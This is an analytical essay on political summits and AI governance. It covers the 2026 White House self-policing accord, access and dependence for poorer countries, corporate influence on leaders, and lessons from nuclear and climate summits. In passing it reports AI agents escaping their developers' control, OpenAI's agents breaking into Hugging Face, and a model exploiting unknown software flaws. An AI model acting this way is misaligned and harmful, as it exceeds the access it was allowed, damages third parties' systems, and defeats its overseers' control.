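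Vance acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. According to *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), edited by the GitHub user lmmx, he ended by comparing AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which was dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool for liberty in the right ones. He added that safety still mattered but that opportunity should come first for now.

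Trump took the same position on 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that he promised to "never stifle" a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Several company heads had been asking for a slowdown. Trump had lunch with many of the industry's leaders that day, then announced that he and they had signed a voluntary White House Accord.

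Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord includes internal controls, internal risk reviews, outside audits and board oversight, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). It also covers protection against AI systems gaining unauthorized access to computers, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. He called the accord "morally binding", but no authority can enforce it. The text leaves open turning its measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

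A company without an outside auditor would have to hire one to honor the accord, but it could still release a model even if the auditor found a serious fault. Elon Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company grading only its own. Trump pointed out that the Justice Department and the FBI could still act, but they mostly investigate crimes that have already happened.

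The day before the signing, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model because it had failed the company's own safety tests. That is good evidence that self-policing sometimes works. The summer's incidents are evidence against it, since they happened at companies that already had internal controls.

A more basic objection is that racing for a lead could destroy what the winner hopes to gain, since a country that loses control of its own system gets little benefit from having built it first. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security institute RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that a race to the bottom between the leading nations was the most direct path to losing control of very advanced AI.

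Defenders of the race can reply that China will not stop, and that a lead gives American companies time to make their models safe before rivals catch up. The argument is reasonable, but it works only if the leading country is willing to use some of that time. On the day of the accord, Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot". If he was right, the country could spend a few more months on testing without losing its lead. If the lead is small, extra testing is riskier, but companies also have less time to make their models safe. Trump has not said when he would be willing to slow down.

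Much of the work on frontier risk fits Vance's aims fairly well. Protecting chips and models from theft keeps them away from criminals as well as foreign governments, and no leading country wants a criminal gang to use an AI model to shut down its power stations. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought cooperation on the security of the most advanced models would win support in Washington more easily than broad regulation, because it leaves most businesses alone.

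The Trump administration has accepted some of this work. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report that the American testing institute announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. They are less impressed by Trump's June order on frontier models, because the only purpose it gives for early access is to identify which models the order covers.

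The two aims become incompatible when reducing risk requires a slower pace. A government can test models and still race as long as the tests never delay anything important. If test results suggest waiting six months, the government has to choose between waiting and racing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for a slowdown that month, said after the White House lunch that "whoever wins AI wins" and also that the risks were very real. He can believe both, but they lead to different decisions about when to release a model. The United States and China could agree to slow down together, perhaps through the talks that Trump and Xi Jinping have begun, but each would have to stop trying to get ahead of the other.

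### Countries with little computing power

In Paris, Vance thanked Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-host, for a point about AI and work. Vance took it as support for his own view that AI would make people more productive without replacing them. A year later Modi hosted the next summit in New Delhi, which had "Impact" in its name, while the first summit in the series had "Safety". Vance and Modi could both welcome the change of emphasis, but Vance was offering other countries American technology, which alone would not give them skilled people or a say in how companies develop it.

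Several African leaders have taken up the subject in person. Kagame helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, along with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues report that the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. At the Bridgetown summit in November, Mottley warned that inequality would grow if only a few wealthy regions could develop and govern AI. She asked for immediate investment in local infrastructure, training and more diverse data, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*.

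Computing power is very unevenly distributed. A UN scientific panel found in its first report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries, most of which are not poor, share the remaining tenth or so. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the largest American cloud and AI companies plan to invest more than the annual output of many countries.

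High-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, which detect cyber attacks, warn others and help victims recover, according to a World Bank report. The report also says that six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the main international association. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited the report before the Bridgetown summit, but according to HeadTopics he said that high-income countries had 500 teams and low-income countries only six. This widely quoted comparison mixes teams with countries, and it overstates the difference because a poor country might have a team that never joined the association. A fairer comparison would give the share of countries in each income group with a member team. The poorest countries would probably still do badly, since the World Bank also found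 that developing countries typically lack experienced security staff.

The exclusion is less complete when it comes to using AI. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank. People in Nairobi or Dhaka can often use a chatbot if they have a phone and a connection, but hardly any of them can influence how its developer trains it, which languages it handles well or who may use the next version. The UN panel similarly distinguished between access to AI and the ability to shape it.

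The strongest argument for putting access first is that poor countries have more to gain from today's models and a smaller share of jobs to lose. A rural clinic without a specialist could benefit more from a diagnostic tool than a London hospital with dozens of specialists. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. It also suggests that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. A government that believes this has good reason to care more about electricity and training than about safety tests at frontier AI companies.

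Governments seem to think this way. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking does not measure the gap between the two priorities, and a government can want both, but it helps explain why summits that began with catastrophic risk have given more and more time to development.

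The claim that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade deserves some skepticism. That progress depends on closing gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and the quality of institutions, which governments and donors have been trying to close for decades. Evidence that AI tools improve public services is still thin. The World Bank notes that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

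A stronger objection is that spreading AI quickly could hurt the newly connected countries first. Misuse does more damage where courts, regulators and security services are weak. In 2022, Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals attacked its government with ransomware. AI makes such attacks easier. In December 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Both countries are richer than those with the fewest cybersecurity specialists, which could suffer more.

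People who put access first can answer that this vulnerability is part of the exclusion they complain about. However careful a developer is, some attacks will get through, and a country with nobody to respond will suffer more from them. In an interview for Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill said that risks arise wherever people use AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only at the frontier. Training people in Rwanda or Barbados to test a model before a ministry buys it would serve both access and safety.

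One institution can work on both access and safety. António Guterres said in Bridgetown that a UN-supported network for AI skills had 27 centres in five regions, and he has proposed a global fund to pay for more capacity, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He also wanted countries to share lessons from serious incidents and use comparable tests. "Safety must travel with the technology," he said, as quoted in Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. The same centres could train the health ministry staff who buy AI systems and those who test them, if donors pay for both.

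Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, and that it needed to spread faster in the global South. Microsoft sells AI services, so he has a commercial interest in the second claim. The two claims are compatible, because building stronger models and spreading existing ones are separate activities. The World Bank argues that developing countries can gain a great deal from cheap tools that work by text message or voice call. A farmer who gets crop advice on a basic phone would lose very little if OpenAI released its next frontier model six months late.

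Access and safety conflict when a developer limits who can use a powerful model. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found and exploited previously unknown security flaws in every major web browser tested and in Linux, which runs much of modern computing. Giving such a model only to trusted security teams is a sensible precaution, but the poorest countries have few teams that a company would recognise. These countries can still install the fixes others make, as long as they have someone to do it. An international rule on restricted models could reserve some access for defenders in the poorest countries, and leaders from those countries are the most likely to ask for it.

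Mottley's position also shows why a leader can want wider access to AI and still favour regulation. She argued in Bridgetown that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Trump and Vance would be unlikely to agree. In a video message to the same summit, Emmanuel Macron proposed that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. The European Union might be able to enforce such a condition, but Barbados would have difficulty because its market is so small that a company could lose all its customers there with little effect on its business.

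### Depending on another country's decisions

The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave other governments a practical reason to want models of their own. It shut out citizens of allied countries as well as those of rival ones. An allied government that had planned to use Mythos to find flaws in its networks would have had no say in the decision and no obvious court in which to challenge it.

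Vance had promised in Paris sixteen months earlier that the United States would be the "partner of choice" for countries adopting AI, and had warned them that buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He was right that a supplier can gain power over its customers, but the June order showed that this is also true of a democratic supplier, which may use that power for reasons its customers do not share.

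Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that by July many signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, minerals and AI, were seeking reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. They also said that several firms were turning to Chinese models, or mixing the two, where American ones were harder to get or afford. The participants spoke anonymously, so it is hard to judge how common this was. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the summary, argued separately that the restriction had damaged American hopes of exporting AI.

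China has presented itself as the alternative. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up its World AI Cooperation Organization, which China describes as a way to help countries build their own capabilities. No Western country signed and few African ones did, and some participants in the same discussion thought it was mostly for show. Switching from an American supplier to a Chinese one would still leave a country just as dependent on a foreign one.

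The obvious objection to building national models is the cost. The World Bank does not consider frontier models a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries, because they require scarce chips, large data centres and world-class researchers. A country that managed to train one might spend billions and still depend on the US government, which could also restrict the American-designed chips it would probably need.

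Supporters of national AI can answer that a country needs a tolerable fallback more than it needs the best model. The World Bank describes an imaginary software developer in São Paulo who uses tools from Anthropic and the French company Mistral, builds her app on a model from China's DeepSeek and rents servers from a large cloud company. If Anthropic's models suddenly disappeared, she would have a difficult week but could probably carry on. A government can likewise buy from several suppliers and make sure its systems work with each of them. It can also keep copies of open models, which anyone may download and run, on computers it controls.

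Keeping an open model as a fallback is much cheaper than competing with OpenAI, but the model may be too weak for tasks such as defending a network against the newest attacks, where losing access would hurt most. Good open models may also become scarce. According to the World Bank, open models' share of notable new releases has been falling steadily since 2020.

Open models also create the sharpest conflict between independence and frontier safety. A government with its own copy is protected because nobody abroad can take it away. But criminals can also keep their copies, even if testers later discover that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. A government could reduce the problem by using weaker open models for ordinary services and accepting some dependence on a foreign supplier for the most dangerous capabilities. It would then want a promise from the supplier's government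 about notice and continued access, which leaders could usefully negotiate.

Running a model domestically can make safety easier in other ways. The emergency switch that Mottley wants would be easier to build for a system on a government's own servers than for one hosted abroad. The government's testers can also examine the model without asking a foreign company for permission.

More frontier developers would make a slowdown harder to agree on. At the Paris summit in 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and he has since become one of the more active leaders on frontier risk. He may be sincere about both. But a slowdown needs the consent of each new country with a frontier company, and that country's leader will be under pressure to protect the investment. The leader would also have something to offer in negotiations.

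## The objection that companies gain most from leaders' attention

A leader who wants AI investment has a reason to listen to the companies that can provide it. Critics of the summits think leaders already listen to them far too much. Leaders learn about frontier AI largely from the firms that build it, so the firms can steer the conversation towards distant catastrophes and away from the harm their products do now. An executive who sits beside a president starts to look like the state's partner rather than the head of a business the state ought to supervise. A leader who comes home from a summit with a promise from the companies may also feel less need to pass a law.

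An executive can sincerely fear his company's models and still benefit when a prime minister asks him what to do about them, so the objection doesn't depend on anyone lying.

### From Bletchley Park to Buckingham Palace

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners made this objection in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the main British union federation, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (2023), by Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

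They called the summit a "missed opportunity" and a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculative risks from systems whose makers also wanted to shape the rules. They were more worried about people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, or lenders profiling people unfairly by postcode. They asked for the communities most exposed to such harms to have an "equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

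A few critics did attend the summit. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, reported that its head, Amba Kak, was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table. In her speech to the leaders and executives, which the institute published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she said that a handful of companies were becoming too powerful, and that people without a financial interest in the outcome should lead the discussion. She welcomed the companies' new promises on testing but thought they would remain fragile until lawmakers made them binding.

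The letter and Kak's speech are good evidence about who attended, but weaker evidence that the companies chose the subject. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had also been warning about catastrophe, and neither was selling a frontier model.

Sunak held his public conversation with Elon Musk on 2 November, the summit's last day. CSIS called the conversation a representative conclusion to the summit, because both events put long-term risks at the front of the debate, but suggested that the summit had more substance. Musk had signed the March letter asking for a pause in AI development, and a few months later he launched an AI company, xAI. The conversation gave him a large audience and an appearance with a prime minister, and nothing in CSIS's account suggests that he had to offer anything in return.

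The AI for Good Global Commission makes this kind of standing more permanent. Paul Kagame launched it with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who runs the UN's telecommunications agency. The executives were guests at the G7's lunch in Évian, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andy Jassy of Amazon are members of the commission alongside presidents and prime ministers. Tanner and colleagues describe the commission as institutionalising the companies' participation.

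The commission's priority is connecting people who are still offline, which would also bring new customers to companies that sell chips and cloud services. But this priority does not fit the claim that companies push leaders towards talk of catastrophe. Companies seem able to work with whatever subject a leader prefers.

According to Stan (2026), in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*, a royal official said before King Charles III's first meeting with the companies that the King would listen and encourage debate without giving his own views. But at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September, he called AI's substance and pace "deeply concerning" and asked whether people needed means of control before it was too late, ABC News reported in *The king and AI* (2026). Huang, speaking after him, said each company should hold back its own unsafe products.

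Some of the guests came from outside companies. They included the British AI minister, people from civil society and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, and Buckingham Palace confirmed that China was represented, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation then ran confidential discussions to turn the meeting into a text, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

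The resulting Dumfries House Principles, launched on 4 December, are sharper than one might expect given that companies helped draft them. One principle states that "technical power confers no right to govern". The principles call for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons and for AI that replicates itself. They also say that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, The National reported.

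Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that the principles include no enforcement and no duty to report, and that no company has formally signed them. Royal sources treated the companies' help and attendance as signs of support. Khaleej Times quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation". A company can therefore praise the principles at the palace and later ignore them without penalty.

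The king could not have passed a law, so it is hard to argue that the principles replaced one. Andy Burnham, who could propose one, has a separate plan for Britain to use its G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The critics will have a much better case if the companies cite their work with the king as a reason to weaken that agreement.

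The companies also employ people whom leaders already know. George Osborne, who spoke for OpenAI at the launch, used to run Britain's finance ministry. Tino Cuéllar, who praised the Bletchley summit in 2023 as head of the Carnegie Endowment, represented Anthropic at Dumfries House. Such people can usefully explain government to engineers, but they also get a hearing that a union official might wait months for.

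### Losing control of companies

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the intention behind the September call for control of frontier models, but said politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies would carry on in the meantime. According to the Swiss financial site cash.ch, he wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws and make developers liable. He expected the recklessness to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

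Spielkamp (2026) explains the reasoning behind this objection in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis*. He cites Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, who points out that an AI agent can hack something only if people give it computing power, energy, money and access rights. Spielkamp writes that American governments have used strict computer crime laws to threaten activists with long prison sentences. He thinks Sam Altman should also have had reason to fear prison after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though Altman apparently had none.

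This argument rightly identifies who should answer for the damage, but it doesn't remove the technical problem. A company can give an agent access to a network without being able to predict what the agent will do there. The threat of prison would give Altman a strong reason to run fewer dangerous tests, but his engineers would still have to work out how to contain the agents in the remaining tests.

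Existing law is also weaker than Spielkamp suggests. The European Commission can ban a model from the market, but the most it could have fined OpenAI on 2025 figures was a little under €400 million, well short of billions, according to ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The EU's AI Office had sent companies more than 30 requests for information by October 2026, but a full case usually takes months or years.

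Criminal cases would be difficult too. American anti-hacking law mainly targets people who break in intentionally, so prosecutors would have to show what somebody at OpenAI meant or knew. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher, told ZDFheute that it was not always clear whether the developer or the user was liable for an agent's attack. Judith Simon, a professor of IT ethics in Hamburg, has proposed prison terms for the heads of AI companies because she doubts that fines deter firms with record revenues, according to Heute's *Haftstrafe für KI-Bosse?* Such sentences would probably require new legislation in most countries.

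The European Commission proposed a law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik*, a commentary on the German news site netzpolitik.org, contrasts that withdrawal with later warnings about self-improving AI from the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who also signed the September call. The withdrawal is better evidence for the critics than any photograph of a leader with an executive, because it concerns legislation. But it doesn't show that AI companies caused the Commission to drop the proposal.

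An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects how it enforces its rules. A civil servant in the AI Office cannot decide to risk a trade dispute by fining an American company. The heads of government and von der Leyen would have to accept that risk. AlgorithmWatch's remedy therefore also needs leaders' attention, though for a different task from the one they have mostly done.

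### What companies know and what they ask for

Leaders can't simply stop talking to the companies, because the companies hold information that states lack. Experts in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues complained that outsiders see little of how frontier developers handle risk internally, beyond what the developers choose to publish.

The Swiss AI researcher Angela Müller argues in Watson's *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»* that nobody needs a doctorate in computer science to regulate AI, and that states already regulate other complicated industries, such as pharmaceuticals. A drug company knows far more about its new drug than the regulator does, but it has to hand over its trial data before it can sell the drug. AI companies' knowledge is a good reason to question them, but it is a stronger reason to give somebody the legal power to demand answers. The EU has begun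 to do this. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty uncertain.

Some executives have asked for rules that would bind them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such important decisions (Rogelberg, 2025). On 10 June 2026 he went further, calling for mandatory third-party testing and saying that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks (Fiegerman, 2026). Two days later, the American order took two of Anthropic's models offline. Anthropic's objection was consistent with Amodei's proposal because the order was based on users' nationality rather than test results. The order also shows that a government with the power to block models could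 hurt Anthropic.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Donald Trump on AI, sees Amodei's requests as "regulatory capture". He argues that Anthropic is using fear to obtain strict rules that it can meet easily but smaller rivals cannot, according to Fortune (2026). Civil society groups suspect instead that the companies talk about danger to avoid regulation. Either suspicion could be true of a particular proposal. But if asking for rules and avoiding them both count as proof of capture, nothing a company does could count against the charge.

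It makes more sense to judge each proposal on its details. A testing duty that applies only to the most capable models would cost a small start-up very little. The choice of regulator deserves more suspicion. In August Amodei endorsed a central regulator like FINRA, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). FINRA oversees American stockbrokers under a federal commission's supervision, but the brokers fund it and have seats on its board. If AI companies funded their regulator in this way, leaders would need to know who appointed its testers and who could overrule them.

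Another reply is that governments can deal with present harms and catastrophic risks together. The 2023 letter partly supported this view, arguing that tackling today's problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones. Incident reports and liability rules can serve both purposes. Mia Mottley wants a company to have to pay whenever its agent hacks a bank, which would also give the company a reason to prevent something worse.

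Other problems overlap much less. A warehouse worker who loses her job because of a scheduling program needs employment law and a tribunal, and testing frontier models for biological dangers won't help her. A government has enough departments to work on both, but a two-day summit may not have time for both. Britain's narrow agenda at Bletchley Park was defensible if ministers dealt with the other harms elsewhere. Two years later, however, the country still relied on existing regulators to apply five principles that had no legal force, according to Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap*. The people who wrote to Sunak could reasonably feel that the government had still not addressed their concerns.

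### What independent briefings might have changed

If nobody with a financial interest in AI had briefed Sunak in 2023, he would probably have worried about much the same dangers, because Bengio and other academics feared them too. His own officials studied the risks before his October speech, and the speech still gave these dangers prominence.

Independent advisers might have persuaded Sunak to rely less on the companies' promises. Kak asked at Bletchley Park why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits. An adviser could have asked Sunak the same question in private, and then asked what would happen if a company refused to give his institute's testers access, as many reportedly did the following spring. Sunak could then have prepared a short bill giving the institute a right of access. He might have rejected the idea anyway, since he opposed early regulation partly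 on principle.

Trump does not fit the critics' objection well, because he refused the slowdown that several company heads wanted. Huang had also opposed it, so Trump did not defy the whole industry, but his own enthusiasm for growth is enough to explain why he preferred a voluntary accord to a law.

Better advice might have made more difference to his government's earlier intervention over Anthropic's Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says the White House acted without specific legal authority or concrete thresholds, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. With test results and pre-agreed thresholds, officials would have had a reason to restrict the model or leave it alone, and Anthropic would have known what to expect.

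A useful briefing for a leader might begin with the government's testers, who would report what a particular model could do and what they could not test. A cyber security official could describe recent attacks. A scientist who fears the technology could then debate one who doubts the danger, so the leader hears where they disagree. Someone, for example a union official or a consumer lawyer, should also speak for people AI already affects. The company would speak last, when the leader knew enough to challenge it.

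Everyone at these meetings, including the independent experts, should say who pays them. The Brookings Institution, which published the summary by Tanner and colleagues, discloses that its donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and says that the donations do not influence its findings. Disclosure is more practical than excluding every expert with some connection to the industry, which might leave a leader with few to consult.

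Kak asked whether the testers would have enough money, access and legal protection to do the job, and the right incentives. Even government testers can have trouble getting access. The EU's cyber security agency tests the most important models itself, but it waited months for access because of a temporary American export ban, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only evaluators. That would let evaluators see details of a weakness that criminals could exploit if the company published them. Several participants also wanted testing to continue after release, because models change. A leader could begin each briefing by asking the company which of the evaluators' findings it disputes and what evidence it has.

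## Do leaders' meetings change what states do? Nuclear, climate and economic summits

People who disagree about how much national leaders should personally engage with frontier AI mostly differ on four questions. Do leaders' meetings change what states do? Have governments and companies kept the promises they made at AI summits? Does leaders' attention last? Can other countries make progress without the United States and China? The AI summits began only in 2023, so the best evidence on the first question comes from older meetings about nuclear weapons, climate change and the economy.

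### Reykjavik, 1986

In September 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to Ronald Reagan asking for a quick one-on-one meeting. Arms talks had made little progress since the two men met in Geneva the year before. They met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) published once-secret papers from both governments, including both sets of transcripts, so historians know unusually well who offered what.

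American officials expected very little. The State Department's briefing book suggested that the best result would be a limit on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. Gorbachev offered much more, proposing to halve both sides' long-range nuclear weapons, remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and promise to stay for ten years in the treaty that limited missile defences. Before the meeting ended, he and Reagan were discussing how to get rid of nuclear weapons altogether.

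They failed to agree because of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles, partly from space. Gorbachev wanted to confine the research to laboratories for ten years, but Reagan insisted on testing. Reagan saw the system as insurance against a madman who kept a few missiles after everyone else had given theirs up. Gorbachev feared that it would let the United States strike first. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev didn't believe him and said the Americans would not even share milking machines. A Soviet adviser, Georgy Arbatov, told the American team that its proposal required "an exceptional level of trust".

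Officials could not keep up with the two leaders. Reagan met his advisers on the first evening to give instructions for the experts' overnight talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Savranskaya and Blanton's papers show that the American experts still spent the night negotiating from proposals made in January. After the summit Reagan's government retreated. His directive of 3 November kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but not that of abolishing all nuclear weapons, and the military chiefs warned that even the smaller goal would require far more spending on conventional forces. By then Gorbachev had moved towards Reagan's position on testing, but the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken the president.

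Fourteen months after meeting at Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The press had widely called the meeting a failure, as Klein recounts for the History Channel, but the two leaders had agreed there to remove such missiles from Europe and keep only a hundred warheads each elsewhere. Gorbachev had also accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which his predecessors had long refused. Few officials on either side could have offered so much on their own authority.

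The summit was only one cause of the treaty. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, and the National Security Archive (2016) traces the later breakthrough partly to Gorbachev's public plan of January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev refused to sign anything on intermediate-range missiles unless Reagan gave way on missile defence. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and negotiators needed most of the year to write the treaty. The two leaders might have reached a similar agreement without Reykjavik, but probably later, because each had learned there how much the other would concede.

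### The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated over weapons they commanded, but Barack Obama needed dozens of other governments to act when he called a summit on nuclear security in 2009. He wanted to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials for a nuclear bomb. Terrorists cannot realistically make either, so guarding or removing existing stocks is the most effective way to stop them. Forty-seven countries took part in the first summit, in Washington in 2010. Six more joined for Seoul in 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. The third summit was in The Hague in 2014, and the last was in Washington in 2016.

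Each government was supposed to bring a promise to do something itself, such as convert a research reactor to safer fuel. Diplomats called these promises "house gifts". From 2012, groups of countries also brought joint promises, or "gift baskets". A country could pledge to give up its uranium without waiting for fifty others to agree on a text. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits* describes this as an "opt-in" model, which governments later copied for work on global health security. The model also gave officials a deadline, since few presidents want to arrive at a summit without a promise.

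Governments kept most of their summit promises, though the counts differ. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, cited a finding that countries had completed about 60% of their 2010 promises within roughly a year. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reported that countries had kept over three-quarters of the 260 or so promises from the first three summits. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, counted more than 935 commitments across all four summits, an average of 18 per country. The White House was assessing its own project, and such totals can count a training course the same as the removal of enough uranium for a bomb.

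The movement of nuclear material is better evidence. Serbia and Chile gave up their highly enriched uranium soon after the first summit, and Ukraine removed more than half of its stock in 2010. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that at least eight participating countries eliminated their stocks of weapons-usable material during the series. They also report that the number of countries with such material fell from more than 50 to 22, but much of that fall came before the summits, because the United States had been paying to remove and secure material abroad since the Soviet Union broke up. The summits probably sped up a programme that already had money and experienced staff.

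Leaders' attention also seems to have helped a treaty amendment gain enough ratifications to take effect. In 2005 states agreed to extend an older convention, which covered nuclear material in international transport, to civilian material in storage and use, but at first too few ratified the change. The number of ratifications grew fivefold between 2009 and 2016 and reached the required level just before the last summit. Some governments would have ratified anyway, but they came under pressure to do so at the summits, and the timing strongly suggests that this pressure had some effect.

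The nuclear security summits did much less about the material in weapons programmes, which most participants did not have and the nuclear powers did not want to discuss. There was still no binding global standard for guarding civilian material either. In 2014 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that several countries with large stocks had stayed out of important "gift baskets", the joint pledges made by groups of countries at the summits. It also noted that Obama's budget request had cut money for nuclear security. Hosting fifty leaders on the subject evidently did not protect its funding at home, whether because Obama lost the argument or because he chose not to make it.

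By 2016 leaders were tired of the nuclear security summits and agreed to stop holding them. They approved plans for five existing bodies, including the UN, Interpol and the IAEA, and 13 new "gift baskets", or joint pledges by groups of countries. Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* points out that many of these pledges built on earlier ones. The leaders also created a contact group of senior officials, whose tasks included meeting every year and assessing whether countries kept their promises, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents.

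This careful handover only partly worked. In an essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report, Laura Holgate, Obama's sherpa for the summits, describes how the United States tried to get countries to bring new promises to the IAEA's ministerial meeting in December 2016. The effort mostly failed, even though the countries arguing over the text were largely those that had been most active in the summits. Less than two years after the last summit, she wrote, officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. She blamed, among other things, budget disputes, Russian obstruction and resentment among countries that Obama had not invited.

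Holgate concluded that leadership from the top still matters, which is unsurprising because she had spent years organising it. Her admission that the successor bodies disappointed her is more persuasive, because she had helped design the handover. The uranium that countries had shipped away did not come back and the new laws remained, but new promises depended on leaders meeting again.

### Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015

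Climate conferences come close to an experiment on when leaders should arrive. At Copenhagen in December 2009, 115 leaders came for the last three days. Negotiators had left them a draft of nearly 200 pages with thousands of brackets around disputed wording, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Ministers and presidents could not negotiate from that draft, so a small group of leaders and their aides wrote a new text, the Copenhagen Accord.

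Many delegates first learned of the Accord on the internet, after Obama had announced it and left for home. Energy Voice reported that the leaders' late arrival had also paralysed the work of the expert negotiators, who had to look after their ministers and heads of state. In a final session that lasted nearly thirteen hours, Venezuela, Bolivia and a few others denounced the process as undemocratic. Most countries wanted to adopt the Accord, but the conference worked by consensus, so it only "took note" of the text.

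The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, complained that leaders had come to the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit badly prepared. For the Paris summit six years later, he and the French hosts put more work into briefing leaders and invited them for the opening, according to a retrospective in the Lincoln Daily News. More than 150 heads of state and government came on 30 November 2015. The hosts gave them three minutes each, according to the World Economic Forum's *How the world got a climate deal* (2015). Most then went home, and ministers and officials negotiated for another twelve days before adopting the Paris Agreement. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015) credits the French with learning from Copenhagen that leaders should give political guidance and leave the text to others.

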